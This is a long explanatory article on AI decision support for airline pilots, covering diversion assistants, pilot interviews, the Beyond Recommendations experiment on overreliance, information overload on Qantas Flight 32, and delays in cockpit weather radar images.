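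The associations also have an interest in the outcome. IFALPA's *Two Pilots, One Priority* opposes plans to fly airliners with fewer pilots on the flight deck, and software that made good decisions would strengthen the case for those plans. DLR has an interest too, because it wants to bring its app to market.

The two sides mostly agree about data processing. ECA and IFALPA want designers to make the best use of AI's ability to process large amounts of data. They see promise in using AI for flight data monitoring, in which airlines search recordings of past flights for signs of danger. AI can find patterns in these recordings that people would struggle to detect or take a long time to find, though the associations want experienced staff to work out the causes.

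DLR's EIAAA app may already satisfy most of their conditions, since it explains its ratings and leaves the choice to the crew. But the ring around each airport shows how well that airport rates, not how certain that rating is. An ordered list is also close to a recommendation, because a tired crew can simply take the airport at the top.

### Plan B

The other objection comes from researchers in Munich who asked pilots to recall their own diversions. For *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (2022), Storath, Zhang and colleagues interviewed three pilots, and they called their analysis loose and their findings preliminary. A year later, Zhang and colleagues reported on eight pilots, who averaged about 10,000 flying hours. The later paper repeats quotations from the earlier one, so the eight apparently include the original three, which would make the two papers part of one growing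 study.

Each interview lasted about two hours, over video. For the first half hour the pilot described a difficult diversion while the researchers drew up a timeline. They then demonstrated two mock-ups of a diversion assistant, using the heart-attack emergency:

- **Global Suggestions** asks the pilot to set and order the criteria, then ranks the airports and marks one as recommended. The figures for Frankfurt and its neighbours in the worked example came from this screen.
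- **Local Hints** provides continuous support. It shows the surrounding airports throughout the flight without ranking them by suitability, and flags single items that need attention, such as a storm on the route. In an emergency the pilot enters what has happened and the hints change to suit.

The pilots described a diversion as a process that starts in normal flight, or even before it. If the forecast is bad, they load extra fuel. They always prepare an alternate airport and keep checking that it is still usable. One pilot bound for Hamburg had planned on Hanover as his alternate. He realised that if half of Hamburg's traffic went there too, he might have to circle until he no longer had the fuel to go anywhere else, so he landed at an airport along the way. Another recalled a diversion at Nice in which the crew consulted nothing at the moment of decision and carried out their plan. He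 would have liked software to help him long before then.

To learn how pilots would deal with a system that had missed something, Storath and colleagues also asked each pilot to imagine that the best-looking airport lay in a no-fly zone the software didn't know about. This is a question about trust calibration, or how well a person's trust in a system matches its reliability in the case at hand. The pilots disliked the question. One replied that if he had to use the system with that worry in mind, he wouldn't use it at all, because it would occupy him more than making the decision himself. Seven of the eight said they would use such a tool only if it was reliable.

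Yet six of the same eight pilots said they would double-check the tool's output, and five would make their own decision before looking at it. Zhang and colleagues think these answers are consistent because pilots want a tool they can work into their own reasoning and resent one they have to monitor for errors. The pilots may also want the advice checked but not want to spend time checking it. Interviews can't show what they would do with a sick passenger and 40 minutes to land.

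Diversions are also rare. One pilot counted four or five in twelve years, so a tool that he opened only in emergencies would always be unfamiliar. If the decision begins in normal flight, and pilots refuse to work out during an emergency how far to trust a tool, then support should start before the emergency. Storath and colleagues conclude that designers should aim to support situation awareness rather than the decision itself. A crew would then already know the surrounding airports and how the software behaves when an emergency began.

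The interviews support these premises better than they support the preferred design. An unobtrusive assistant seemed to be the favourite among three pilots, but among eight, five preferred Global Suggestions, which recommends an airport, and two preferred Local Hints. Five would have liked a combination. Four saw no great difference in what the two versions did, and much of the preference came from the tidier screen and the ranking. All the pilots judged demonstrations they couldn't operate, and they disagreed about which version would be faster under pressure. *Beyond Recommendations* later compared continuous support with recommendations in an experiment.

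One pilot's remark also supports the associations' concern about liability. He told Storath and colleagues that if something went wrong, a screenshot from a certified system would help him defend his decision before a judge. A pilot who thinks this way has a reason to follow the software even when he disagrees with it.

Developers can quote the same pilots in their favour, since seven of the eight said such a tool would be most valuable for having the relevant information ready. In DLR's *Study on the Next Generation Intelligent Cockpit* (2025), one of the project's leaders reports the same wish, for a system that prepares and displays everything a crew needs for a diversion.

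### Do reflective pilots decide better?

Both objections assume that pilots gain something by thinking a decision through. In *Examining flight time, cognitive reflection, workload, stress and metacognition on decision making*, Mohan, Simonovic and colleagues (2024) looked for a link between reflection and performance in 104 pilots at one international airline. In a simulator, the pilots flew out of Bogotá and faced two emergencies, a loss of instruments and an engine failure. They had to decide whether to continue to Miami, divert or return, and examiners graded their decision-making from 1 to 5.

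Afterwards the pilots took a seven-question test of cognitive reflection, the ability to resist the first answer that comes to mind and work out the right one. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

Pilots with higher test scores tended to get better grades, with a correlation of 0.26. Variation in test scores was therefore associated with about 7% of the variation in grades (0.26 squared). If both sets of scores followed bell curves, about 58 of every 100 pilots in the more reflective half would also be in the better-graded half, compared with 50 by chance. The link is worth taking seriously, but it is much too weak to identify which individual pilots make good decisions.

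The study's summary lists five factors as together accounting for 56% of the variation, but the results table gives 27%. The larger number appears to come from adding the figures for three successive models (6%, 23% and 27%), although each model already includes the one before.

A correlation between reflection and simulator performance doesn't show that reflection improves flying. Pilots who are good with numbers might do well both on the bat-and-ball question and in the simulator, even if reflection makes no difference to their flying. The pilots also flew in pairs, so a pilot's grade may depend partly on the other pilot. Above all, the test measures the ability to override a first impression. Nobody timed how long the pilots paused, so the reflective ones may also have been quick.

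Among pilots with low reflection scores, those with more flying hours got better grades, but flying hours made no clear difference among the rest. This may be because long experience helps pilots recognise patterns, so their first idea can be a good one, as it was for Klein's fire commanders.

*The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* (Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, 2020) describes an approximate test of whether pausing causes pilots to make better decisions. The researchers divided 24 airline pilots into two groups, mostly at random, and taught one group a routine for sudden shocks: calm down, call out what the aircraft is doing, form an idea of the problem, then make a plan. All 24 then flew a simulated light aircraft alone through four surprises, including cargo that slid towards the tail at take-off.

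| Average share of criteria met | Taught the routine | Not taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying responses | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the fault | 50% | 50% |
| Later decisions | 60% | 34% |

The routine clearly improved decisions, such as leaving extra height in case the trouble returned. It also made the pilots slower or less accurate at keeping the aircraft under control. When the cargo slid, at least five of the twelve trained pilots began reading out their instruments before they had recovered, although the researchers had told them to fly the aircraft first. The trained pilots may have been unusually eager to use something they had learned minutes earlier. The routine also includes other steps besides a pause, so it is unclear from the experiment which part helped.

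### What the speed advocates can reply

Crews in emergencies are often stressed and rushed, so critics can make fast advice look worse than it is by comparing it with a calm crew who have time to think. Researchers who studied startle for EASA say it can push pilots into hasty decisions and make them abandon well-learned procedures for the first thing that comes to mind. The crew who switched off the healthy engine of their Boeing 737-400 made that mistake without any advice from software. In the Bogotá simulator, pilots who reported more time pressure got lower grades (a correlation of −0.32), but they rated the pressure after the flight, and deciding badly might well have made some of them remember being rushed. DLR presents Hawkeye as a way to reduce risk and ease the strain on crews, so the fair comparison is with a strained crew working without it.

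Pausing also has a drawback, because airports go out of reach while the aircraft flies on. A backup plan doesn't always avoid this, since a crew may have chosen their alternate airport for its weather and runway, and then find that a heart-attack patient needs a hospital it doesn't have. Software could keep a plan ready for each kind of emergency at every point of the flight, which no crew could do by hand.

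The speed advocates' best reply is that early awareness also depends on fast processing, because hints about the surrounding airports are useful only if a computer keeps them up to date. Those who favour early support can accept this without giving up their conclusion. If the software has gathered the information before the emergency, the crew has a minute for the pause in FORDEC and doesn't need a finished answer from the software to save time.

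### Where the views part

Part of the dispute is about values. No simulator can settle how much blame a pilot should bear for following bad advice. But the three views also rest on different expectations about matters of fact:

- Developers expect crews to be better informed when software gathers and ranks more data for them. Critics expect that some of it will take up attention the crew need for flying.
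- Those who favour early support expect pilots who have seen hints throughout the flight to make better use of the software in an emergency than pilots who meet a recommendation only then. Developers of ranking tools expect a good recommendation to help in either case.
- If pilots reliably notice wrong advice, and notice it quickly, a single recommendation is much less dangerous than the associations fear.
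- The associations expect AI to fail without warning when a situation falls outside its design limits. How much that matters depends on how often the advice is wrong, and on whether the software can signal its own doubt.
- Developers believe that good design and training can keep the speed without these costs. Regulators are working on the same assumption, and EASA (2026) outlines a proposed European rule on the trustworthiness of AI.

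## Whether more data informs pilots or overloads them

Information overload occurs when more information makes a person's decisions slower or worse. Developers and critics agree that, up to some point, a crew with more information should make better decisions. They disagree about how soon a crew in an emergency reaches that point and whether software can delay it.

### Why another fact can do harm

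A pilot can glance at a steady altimeter while talking to a controller, but can't work out a fuel problem while reading a checklist for the brakes. Switching between the two takes time, because a pilot who returns to the fuel problem has to remember where they left off and check whether the figures have changed. Alerts force these switches. A single alarm is useful because it interrupts, but when ten arrive together, each interrupts the response to the others, and the crew have to choose which to answer first.

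A toy calculation shows how more information could first improve a decision and then spoil it. Suppose a crew have ten minutes, each item takes 30 seconds to read, and each fills in 30% of what they still don't know. Score the decision by how much of the picture they have, multiplied by how much time they have left to think about it. After *n* items:

**score = (1 − 0.7ⁿ) × (1 − n/20)**

| Items read | Share of the picture known | Share of time left | Score |
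|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 90% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 83% | 75% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 97% | 50% | 0.49 |
| 15 | over 99% | 25% | 0.25 |

The score peaks at five items. If a clearer display halves the reading time, the peak moves to seven items and rises to 0.76, so no fixed number of items overloads a pilot. The score's fall beyond the peak also depends on the crew reading everything. A crew who stopped after the right five items would lose nothing by having ten more available.

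Textbooks often draw the relationship between the amount of information and the quality of decisions as an upside-down U. The evidence for the falling half, where more information makes decisions worse, is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the 1970s, consumer researchers reported that shoppers chose worse as the number of brands and facts grew. Critics replied that the chance of picking the best brand by luck also falls as brands are added, and that extra facts about the same brands tended to help. Cockpit researchers usually compare only two displays, which is too few to show a curve. The curve is a reasonable explanation of why overload happens, but designers can't use it to work out how many messages a crew can handle.

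### A hundred checklists over Singapore

On 4 November 2010, Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, left Singapore for Sydney. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013) reports that a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst about four minutes after take-off. Fragments tore through the left wing and belly and damaged about 650 wires, which affected the hydraulics, electrics, brakes, flight controls and fuel system.

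The crew learned about the faults from ECAM, the aircraft's electronic centralised monitoring system, which shows each fault with its checklist. The first message reported an overheating turbine and called for 30 seconds at idle thrust. A fire warning replaced it for a second or two, then the overheat message came back and the 30 seconds started again. The first officer had started a stopwatch, so the crew knew the time was up and shut the engine down.

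The pilots' counts of the messages differ. In Australian Flying's *Inside the Qantas A380 Engine Emergency*, David Evans, a senior check captain on the flight deck, recalled 43 in the first minute and about ten more. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, told Shorrock (2019), in *QF32*, that there were 40 checklists in the first second and another 60 over the next few minutes, and that the crew completed about 100 in the air. Some of the gap may come from repeats, because resetting the fuel computers brought back checklists the crew had already done.

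According to the ATSB, the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. That averages 30 seconds to a minute per checklist, depending on whose count is right, but the crew didn't divide their time evenly. At one point they had the fuel page on screen for eight minutes.

Meanwhile, the pilots were missing other information. Cabin crew who had seen the damaged wing tried to call the captain but got no response. The airline sent a message that it was receiving multiple failure reports, and the pilots only had time to acknowledge it. A camera on the tail was showing the fuel leak on the passengers' entertainment screens. The second officer found out when he walked through the cabin and a passenger, himself a Qantas pilot, pointed it out.

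The crew became more selective about following the checklists as they went. When ECAM reported faults in the yellow hydraulic system, which was powered by the two right-hand engines, they wondered whether ECAM had failed, because the damage was on the left. They opened the engine and hydraulic pages, talked it over and decided to carry out the procedures as displayed. But when the fuel checklists called for moving fuel between tanks, they refused because they couldn't be sure that the pipes were intact.

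De Crespigny told Shorrock that he had eventually lost his mental picture of the aircraft and couldn't absorb any more failures. He then "inverted the logic" by asking what still worked instead of what had failed, an idea he credits to the NASA flight director Gene Kranz during Apollo 13. He pictured the A380, with its four million parts, as a light aircraft that needed enough fuel, wings, controls, wheels and brakes to land. The crew checked the engines and fuel every five minutes, and every ten minutes they reconsidered whether to keep flying or land at once.

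The aircraft landed an hour and 50 minutes after take-off and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt. Overload slowed the crew's decisions, but there is little sign that it made them worse. Five pilots were on the flight deck, rather than the usual two and a relief pilot. The ATSB thought two pilots would probably have responded similarly, though perhaps after longer in the air. The flight also had good weather, spare fuel and a long runway nearby, without which the crew might not have been able to take the same 50 minutes.

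### What a faster filter could have done

ECAM already filters data quickly. According to Shorrock, it monitors about 250,000 sensors and parameters and draws on some 1,240 checklists. It sorts alerts into three levels of urgency, puts the most important first and holds many back during busy phases such as take-off. The crew of Flight 32 were therefore seeing filtered information, but with far more faults than pilots normally practise with. De Crespigny said that a pilot in a simulator might work through four checklists, and that on Flight 32 he couldn't tell how many more lay below the ones on his screen.

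Better software could have saved the pilots a lot of work. Evans remembered an instruction to move fuel forward from the tail, followed immediately by a message that the transfer was unavailable. A program could merge the two. It could trace dozens of faults to a few bundles of severed wires and list the systems that still worked, which is what de Crespigny was trying to do in his head. It could also use the loss of roll control and the growing fuel imbalance to predict whether the aircraft would stay controllable at landing speed. ECAM didn't do this, so the pilots had to find out by slowing down and extending the flaps at a safe height.

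But a filter that looks for a single cause might have dismissed the yellow hydraulic faults as stray signals because they were on the wrong side. A filter that ranked problems by size might have put the fuel imbalance first and recommended transferring fuel through a damaged wing. Refusing that transfer turned out to carry little risk, since pilots in later simulator sessions kept control at every imbalance they tested. And no filter could have ranked the leak visible on the tail camera unless its designers had connected it to the camera and trained it to recognize a leak.

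De Crespigny's method of checking also relied on information that a filter might have removed. His first rule, according to his website, QF32 (2012), is "Never act on a single indication." Before starting a checklist, the crew looked in related systems for signs that would confirm the fault. A display that shows one message per problem is faster to read but gives pilots less to check that message against.

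Airbus and de Crespigny disagree about how much of ECAM's output was wrong. Airbus told the ATSB that every message corresponded to a real condition of the aircraft. De Crespigny maintains that many fuel and hydraulic checklists were incorrect, and that some would have made things worse. In QF32 (2015) he blames sensors and software that couldn't distinguish a broken circuit from a reading of zero. The two claims are partly compatible, because a message can describe a real fault even when following its checklist would be a bad idea on an aircraft with twenty other faults. Airbus's own analysis also supports de Crespigny on one point, because it showed that the electrical monitoring system had registered a generator switch as closed when it had physically opened. Airbus announced new software to correct this.

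The landing calculation shows a different weakness. The crew entered nine failed systems into the aircraft's performance software and got "no result". The ATSB explains that they had entered the maximum landing weight, although the aircraft was 41 tonnes heavier. At or below that weight, the software added a safety margin for every failed system; above it, the software added only one margin in total. If each margin were a hypothetical 5%, nine of them would compound to lengthen the landing by 55%. With the true weight, the software calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare. Evans instead remembers the crew removing three or four minor faults until the computer gave an answer. In either account, the pilots had to doubt the software before they could get a useful answer from it. The ATSB warned that getting no result could lead a crew to delay landing or divert unnecessarily.

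### Old weather on a clear screen

A display can also mislead a pilot who isn't overloaded. The radar pictures sent to light aircraft are easy to read, but their time stamps show when a computer assembled each picture, not when the radars detected the rain.

Plane & Pilot's *When Using NEXRAD Can Be Dangerous* explains that the service supplying the radar picture, called a mosaic, may also update it without new data from every radar site. One mosaic can therefore combine radar data of several ages under a single timestamp.

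Suppose a radar completes a scan at 12:00, the service uses it in a mosaic at 12:12, and the pilot looks at the picture at 12:17. The display lists the picture as five minutes old, but it shows the rain where it was 17 minutes ago. A storm moving at 25 knots has travelled seven nautical miles since then, enough to close a gap that still looks open on the display.

The NTSB's 2012 alert about this delay cited two fatal accidents. In the first, a helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, in March 2010, according to the alert's text as reproduced on the Van's Air Force forum. CNN's *NTSB* (2012) reports that the weather data available to the pilot was about five minutes old, and that some firms advertised such pictures as "real time". The second was the flight that broke up with images six to eight minutes old. ABC11's *NTSB issues safety alert on NEXRADs in planes* places it over Bryan,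 Texas, in December 2011. Both delays were far shorter than the 20-minute worst case, so even a few minutes may matter near a storm that is growing or moving fast.

A former NTSB investigator, writing in Aviation Week, found 13 accidents in the board's database whose analysis mentioned these weather pictures. Eight involved loss of control in flight. In March 2020, the pilot of a Piper Malibu near Bishop, Georgia, objected to a controller's heading because it led toward a build-up of cloud. He said he had a gap he could go straight through. The controller warned him of rain about a mile ahead but let him continue. The line of storms was moving east at 25 knots, the picture may have been at least ten minutes old, and the gap was no longer there. The pilot and his two passengers died.

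Accident files leave out the pilots who used a display to avoid a storm, so an experiment for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives better evidence about how pilots read these displays. In *The Influence of Looping Next-Generation Radar on General Aviation Pilots' Flight*, Knecht and Frazier (2015) showed pilots from an Oklahoma flight school a looping film of an hour of invented storm movement on a laptop. The pilots then clicked on the map to draw the route they would fly, and a program calculated how close each route came to hazardous weather. FAA guidance is to stay at least 20 nautical miles away.

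When the storms moved, the pilots became much worse at judging how close their route would take them. The storms' speed made no apparent difference, and neither did whether the gap was opening or closing. Knecht and Frazier had removed the usual delay, so the pilots made these errors with fresh data. The display even included a ring showing how far the aircraft would travel in half an hour. But the pilots only drew their routes and had no controller to ask or clouds to look at, so the results can't show how close they would have flown in practice.

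Sharper weather images may lead pilots to make worse decisions. In a 2004 FAA study described by Aviation Week, pilots looked longer at high-resolution images. The researchers expected such images to encourage pilots to continue and try to fly around or between storms.

Knecht and Frazier recommended more processing, so that the display would project where the storm would be in half an hour and estimate how close the planned route would come to it. This supports the developers, because the computer would do the part of the job that people do badly. But the projection would start from the same delayed scans, and a precise-looking line on the map could make their age even harder to notice than the time stamp does.

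### Assistants that sort the alerts

Developers say AI can reduce overload by reading all the data and showing the pilot only what matters. In *Digital Assistant in Aviation*, Causse, Imbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed assistants built on this idea, including several they had helped develop. Most of the trials were very small, and few measured pilots' decisions.

The simulator trial of HARVIS, a cockpit assistant, comes closest to the test that is needed. During an approach, HARVIS compares airspeed, glide path and configuration with limits set by expert pilots. If the deviation is too large, it suggests a go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing away). It also tracks the pilot's eyes and calls attention to an abnormal reading only if the pilot seems to have missed it. Seven professional pilots flew approaches in an A320 simulator with and without HARVIS. They made more accurate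 and timely go-around decisions with it, but their overall workload did not fall significantly.

The pilots' decisions improved even though their workload did not fall. This matters because developers often treat lower workload as a sign of better decisions. Causse and colleagues think the assistant freed attention, which the pilots then used to keep a broader view of the flight. However, the task suited a filter unusually well, because a go-around is a yes-or-no choice with fairly clear limits.

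The same project did less well at choosing a new route, a task that has no such limits. A second version of HARVIS proposed routes in bad weather or after a failure, using data on the aircraft, nearby airports, forecasts and medical services. Pilots said it sometimes displayed too much information, which added to their workload. Pilots in the diversion experiment in *Beyond Recommendations* also mentioned clutter.

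Other assistants adjust what they show to the state of the pilot:

| Assistant | Pilots | What it does | Effect on performance | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARVIS, approach version | 7 | suggests a go-around | better and timelier decisions | no significant fall |
| AdaptiveCoPilot (2025) | 8 | changes text, sound and visuals to suit measured brain activity | faster completion of tasks | more time in a favourable mental state |
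| FETA (2020) | 5 | speaks up when the pilot neglects an instrument | worse speed control in easy flights, better heading control in hard ones | slightly higher in easy flights |

AdaptiveCoPilot uses a large language model and a headband that estimates mental effort from blood oxygen in the brain. Pilots used it in virtual reality to complete preflight procedures, whose steps are known in advance. They finished sooner, but that isn't evidence that they would choose a better airport.

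FETA, an assistant meant to direct pilots' attention, can also distract them. It compares the pilot's gaze with the habits of 16 experienced pilots and says, for example, "check speed" if the pilot hasn't looked at the airspeed for too long. In an easy approach, where the pilot may not have needed to look, the reminder was an interruption. Causse and colleagues report that a later system, from 2024, also checked whether the flight itself was going wrong before issuing an alert. This greatly reduced unnecessary alerts and still caught real lapses. An alert system can therefore improve by using more data and issuing fewer alerts, as long as the extra data goes to the software and not to the pilot.

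### What the filter leaves out

Filtering messages is riskier than ranking them. Ranking puts a doubtful message at the bottom of the list, where the pilot can still find and judge it. If the software removes the message, the pilot can't judge it and may not know it existed.

Small error rates add up. Suppose an emergency produces 100 messages, five of which are essential, and a filter has a 98% chance of keeping each of those five. If its errors are independent, the chance that it keeps all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. In about one emergency in ten, the crew would not see at least one essential message, and the screen would look as orderly as in the other nine. In an accident like Flight 32, the errors are unlikely to be independent because the same cut wires can corrupt many readings at once.

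Flight 32 also shows how a sensible rule for hiding messages can fail. ECAM holds some messages back until the final phase of flight, which it recognises by the engines shutting down. After landing, the outer left engine would not shut down because the wires to its controls were cut. It ran for about three hours, until firefighters drowned it with foam, so the messages stayed hidden while the crew decided whether to evacuate passengers beside leaking fuel and very hot brakes. Nothing in the ATSB's account suggests that those messages would have changed the decision, and most of the cockpit screens had gone blank anyway. But the designers had assumed that switching off an engine would stop it, and that assumption failed in the kind of emergency where hidden information could matter.

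Designers can reduce the problem by showing how many items the software has set aside and letting the pilot open them. ECAM partly does this by displaying a "MORE" label when its status page has further information. Pilots then have to check the hidden items sometimes to catch the filter's mistakes, but always checking would use up the time the filter was meant to save.

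## An experiment that measured both speed and quality

The Munich researchers whose interviews suggested that support should begin before an emergency then tested the idea. For *Beyond Recommendations*, Zelun Tony Zhang and six colleagues gave each of 32 professional pilots the same three diversions and one of four versions of a diversion assistant. They timed each pilot's choice of airport and left a gap in the assistant's advice to see who would notice it.

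### Four versions of one table

Each pilot flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with a tablet beside the controls. The tablet showed a map of the surrounding airports and a table of their runways, weather, flight times and fuel on arrival. Eight pilots used each version:

- **No AI** showed the plain table once something had gone wrong, with the nearest airport at the top.
- **Recommendations** sorted the table by a score and marked up to three airports as the best. Yellow and red highlights showed where an airport barely met a criterion or failed it.
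- **Continuous support** worked like the Local Hints mock-up from the interviews, with possible problems highlighted in the same colours. A crosswind of 16 knots, for example, might be highlighted only after an engine failure.
- **Both** gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

Even the version without AI gathered the data into a table for the pilots. The experiment therefore measures what the AI's advice adds to that table, and can't show how much time the table saves over today's tools. The pilots thought it would save a lot of time. Thirty of the 32 said the quick overview was the most useful thing about the assistant, and several said that crews at some airlines fill in a similar table by hand as part of FORDEC. One said that when pilots have half an hour of fuel and no time to work everything out, they rely on gut feeling and often don't decide well.

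Timing started when the pilot opened the assistant or switched it to emergency mode, and ended when the pilot announced an airport. This leaves out part of the decision time. After the engine failure, for instance, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine before they turned to the tablet. Pilots also had to think aloud, which let the researchers record their reasons but may have slowed them all down.

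### Three diversions and a missing fact

Before the experiment, the researchers discussed the scenarios with a focus group of four other pilots.

In the first flight, from Geneva to London, an engine failed during the climb. The assistant recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with excellent facilities, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers started with good advice because a real system would be right most of the time and pilots would come to trust it.

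In the next scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The assistant recommended Casablanca, the nearest airport. The focus group had preferred to stay in Europe, so the researchers expected resistance, but 31 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight without AI. Fourteen said they would normally prefer Faro, in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. The scenario was meant to show how pilots treat advice they dislike, but hardly any pilots disliked this recommendation enough to test that.

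The last flight was bound for Hamburg, where the airport closed because of a power failure about an hour before landing. The assistant recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But it didn't take into account that much of Hamburg's other traffic would head there too. One of the pilots in the earlier interviews had experienced this diversion, and Hanover had filled up. The focus group brought up the traffic without prompting and named Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig as good choices. The researchers then gave those airports slightly worse weather to make Hanover look better at first glance.

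The researchers counted an error only if a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. Pilots who asked air traffic control about traffic learned that Hanover was running out of room. This scoring rule fits Orasanu and Martin's advice to judge the process rather than the outcome. The researchers had also warned the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed.

### Where the time went

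| Scenario | Comparison | Average time saved | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | recommendations against no AI | 85 seconds | −4 to 174 |
| Engine failure | continuous support against no AI | 99 seconds | 10 to 188 |
| Engine failure | both against no AI | 119 seconds | 30 to 208 |
| Medical emergency | both against recommendations alone | 82 seconds | −6 to 170 |
| Airport closure | all four groups | no significant difference | |

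In the engine failure, all three AI groups were faster than the group without AI, and the differences among those three were too small to mean much. In the medical emergency, pilots with recommendations were no faster than pilots with the plain table.

With eight pilots in a group, these estimates are rough. Each interval extends almost a minute and a half either side of the estimate, so a real saving of a minute could easily go undetected. The intervals for the 85- and 82-second differences include zero, and the researchers count them as significant only at a 10% threshold, looser than the usual 5%.

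The pattern makes sense if AI saves time only when pilots have to compare options. The engine failure was moderately urgent, and pilots weighed several airports in detail, which rankings and highlights can speed up. In the medical emergency, most looked at the nearest airport and chose it if nothing was wrong with it. The plain table already listed Casablanca first. When Hamburg was closed, pilots were in no hurry and compared airports at length whichever version they had.

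That explains why recommendations gained nothing in the medical emergency, but they also gave pilots a second task on top of the decision itself, which was to review the recommendation. Pilots with recommendations alone tended to treat Casablanca as a finished answer, then look for something against it or check that no other airport was better. Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, describes this as reasoning backward, where the pilot starts from the machine's conclusion and has to work out whether the facts support it. The table had already spared pilots the work of gathering information, so a recommendation could only add checking.

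Pilots who had both kinds of support had already been watching the surrounding airports when the passenger fell ill, and many had Casablanca in mind for anything urgent. Six of the eight used the recommendation to confirm a choice they had already made, which takes less time than evaluating someone else's choice.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers based it on what pilots said aloud and didn't time the checking separately. It also doesn't explain why the group with continuous support alone was not measurably faster than the group without AI, even though five of its eight pilots used a plan they had prepared. If preparation accounts for the 82 seconds, it should have helped them as well. Perhaps the lack of confirmation slowed them, or perhaps some of the 82 seconds is due to chance.

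Preparation didn't always help, either. By the time pilots had dealt with the failed engine, the aircraft had moved and they had to reassess the situation. Continuous support also helps most in emergencies the pilot has anticipated. On the way to Hamburg, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that would force them to land quickly, but they needed a convenient airport near their destination.

### Who thought about the traffic

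| Airport closure (eight pilots per group) | No AI | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided Hanover for other reasons only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Six of the eight pilots with recommendations made the error, against one of the eight without AI. The relative risk, which is one group's error rate divided by the other's, is therefore

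**(6/8) ÷ (1/8) = 6**

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39.18. Statisticians calculate it on the logarithm of the ratio, which is 1.79, with a standard error of

**√(1/6 − 1/8 + 1/1 − 1/8) ≈ 0.96**

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives −0.08 to 3.67, and converting back from logarithms gives the published interval. Nearly all the width comes from the term 1/1, which represents the single error in the group without AI, and one event is a very poor basis for estimating a rate. At the bottom of the interval, recommendations make no difference or even help slightly. The top is hard to take literally, because recommendations could multiply the error rate by 39 only if pilots without AI made this mistake less than 3% of the time.

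The researchers nevertheless report the difference as significant (p = 0.02). The two results don't really conflict. The interval relies on an approximation that works badly for groups of eight, whereas the p-value comes from Fisher's exact test, which counts the ways the errors could be split between the groups. Seven pilots in these two groups made the error. If the version of the assistant had no effect, the chance that at least six of the seven would be in the recommendation group is 261 in 12,870, or 2%.

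That is a one-sided test, which detects only an increase in errors. The researchers chose it because they expected AI to increase overreliance, which means following advice that should have been rejected. A two-sided test would give 4%, still below the usual threshold. A bigger problem is that they made three such comparisons, one for each AI version. The standard correction for multiple comparisons lowers the threshold to 1.7%, which the result just misses. The result is also fragile, because the one-sided figure would have been 6.6% if one more pilot without AI had overlooked the traffic.

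There is fair but not strong evidence that recommendations led pilots into the error. The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations, which is the claim that matters most for the third view of AI in the cockpit, is much weaker. The same test gives a p-value of 0.30 for six errors against four, and 0.16 for six against three. Zhang and Reicherts (2025) write in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* that continuous hints "led to less overreliance" than recommendations. The counts point that way, but with only eight pilots per group, they can't establish it.

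The measure also overstates how well the group without AI did. Two of its pilots avoided Hanover only because Berlin was closer, and never discussed Hanover in any depth. If we instead count the pilots who thought about traffic, there were five without AI, two with recommendations, three with continuous support and five with both. The recommendation group still comes last, but by a smaller margin, and the group with both does as well as the group without AI.

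What the pilots said aloud is more convincing than the counts. Only three pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and started from their own options, and the two who thought of traffic were among those three.

### Fast decisions and bad ones came apart

The AI groups saved time in the engine failure, where nearly all pilots in every group chose the same sensible airport. The errors came in the airport closure, where the recommendation group was no faster than the others. Those pilots had time to think about traffic but used it to compare airports on the criteria in the table. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI made pilots more careless by making them faster.

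The experiment also doesn't rule out haste as a cause of the errors. No scenario combined time pressure with a flawed recommendation, so the results don't show how these pilots would have handled bad advice with a patient on board. The group averages also don't show whether the six pilots who erred decided sooner than the two who didn't. All the pilots faced the scenarios in the same order, so the bad advice came after two good recommendations. That is realistic, but trust built up over the session may have contributed to the errors.

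### Red runways

Half the pilots with continuous support chose Hanover, although nothing on their screens recommended it. The researchers attribute this partly to colour. Several airports, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways with braking rated "medium to good", and the assistant highlighted this in red. Pilots with the plain table saw the same rating but either dismissed it in a few words or didn't mention it. Many pilots with an AI version found the red hard to ignore, even though they agreed the braking was fine. One said that red never looks good to her, which was why she had considered Hanover.

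A row with no red in it looks like the best option, even though highlights are meant only as hints. Marking "medium to good" in red therefore implicitly ranked Berlin lower. This weakens the case for continuous support as a neutral alternative to recommendations, though designers could fix this fault by changing one threshold.

### What the pilots wanted

In interviews after the flights, all the pilots accepted the highlights, though seven stressed that the highlights had to make sense. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or saw no use for them. One pilot feared that crews would glance at the answer and simply go to Hanover. Others thought that questioning the system was part of their job.

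Few pilots asked how the AI worked, but seventeen wanted to know what its figures included, such as whether the flight time covered the approach or whether the stopping margin allowed for a technical failure. Such questions could have exposed the gap at Hanover. Some pilots also edited the criteria to see how the ranking changed. One couldn't get the assistant to recommend his preferred airport however he adjusted them, so he reconsidered his choice. The recommendation improved his reasoning because it conflicted with an opinion he had already formed.

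Several pilots suggested that the assistant should wait to give its recommendation until the pilot had chosen. One captain compared this to his practice of not naming his preferred airport first, so that the first officer would speak freely and might catch his mistakes.

### How far the results carry

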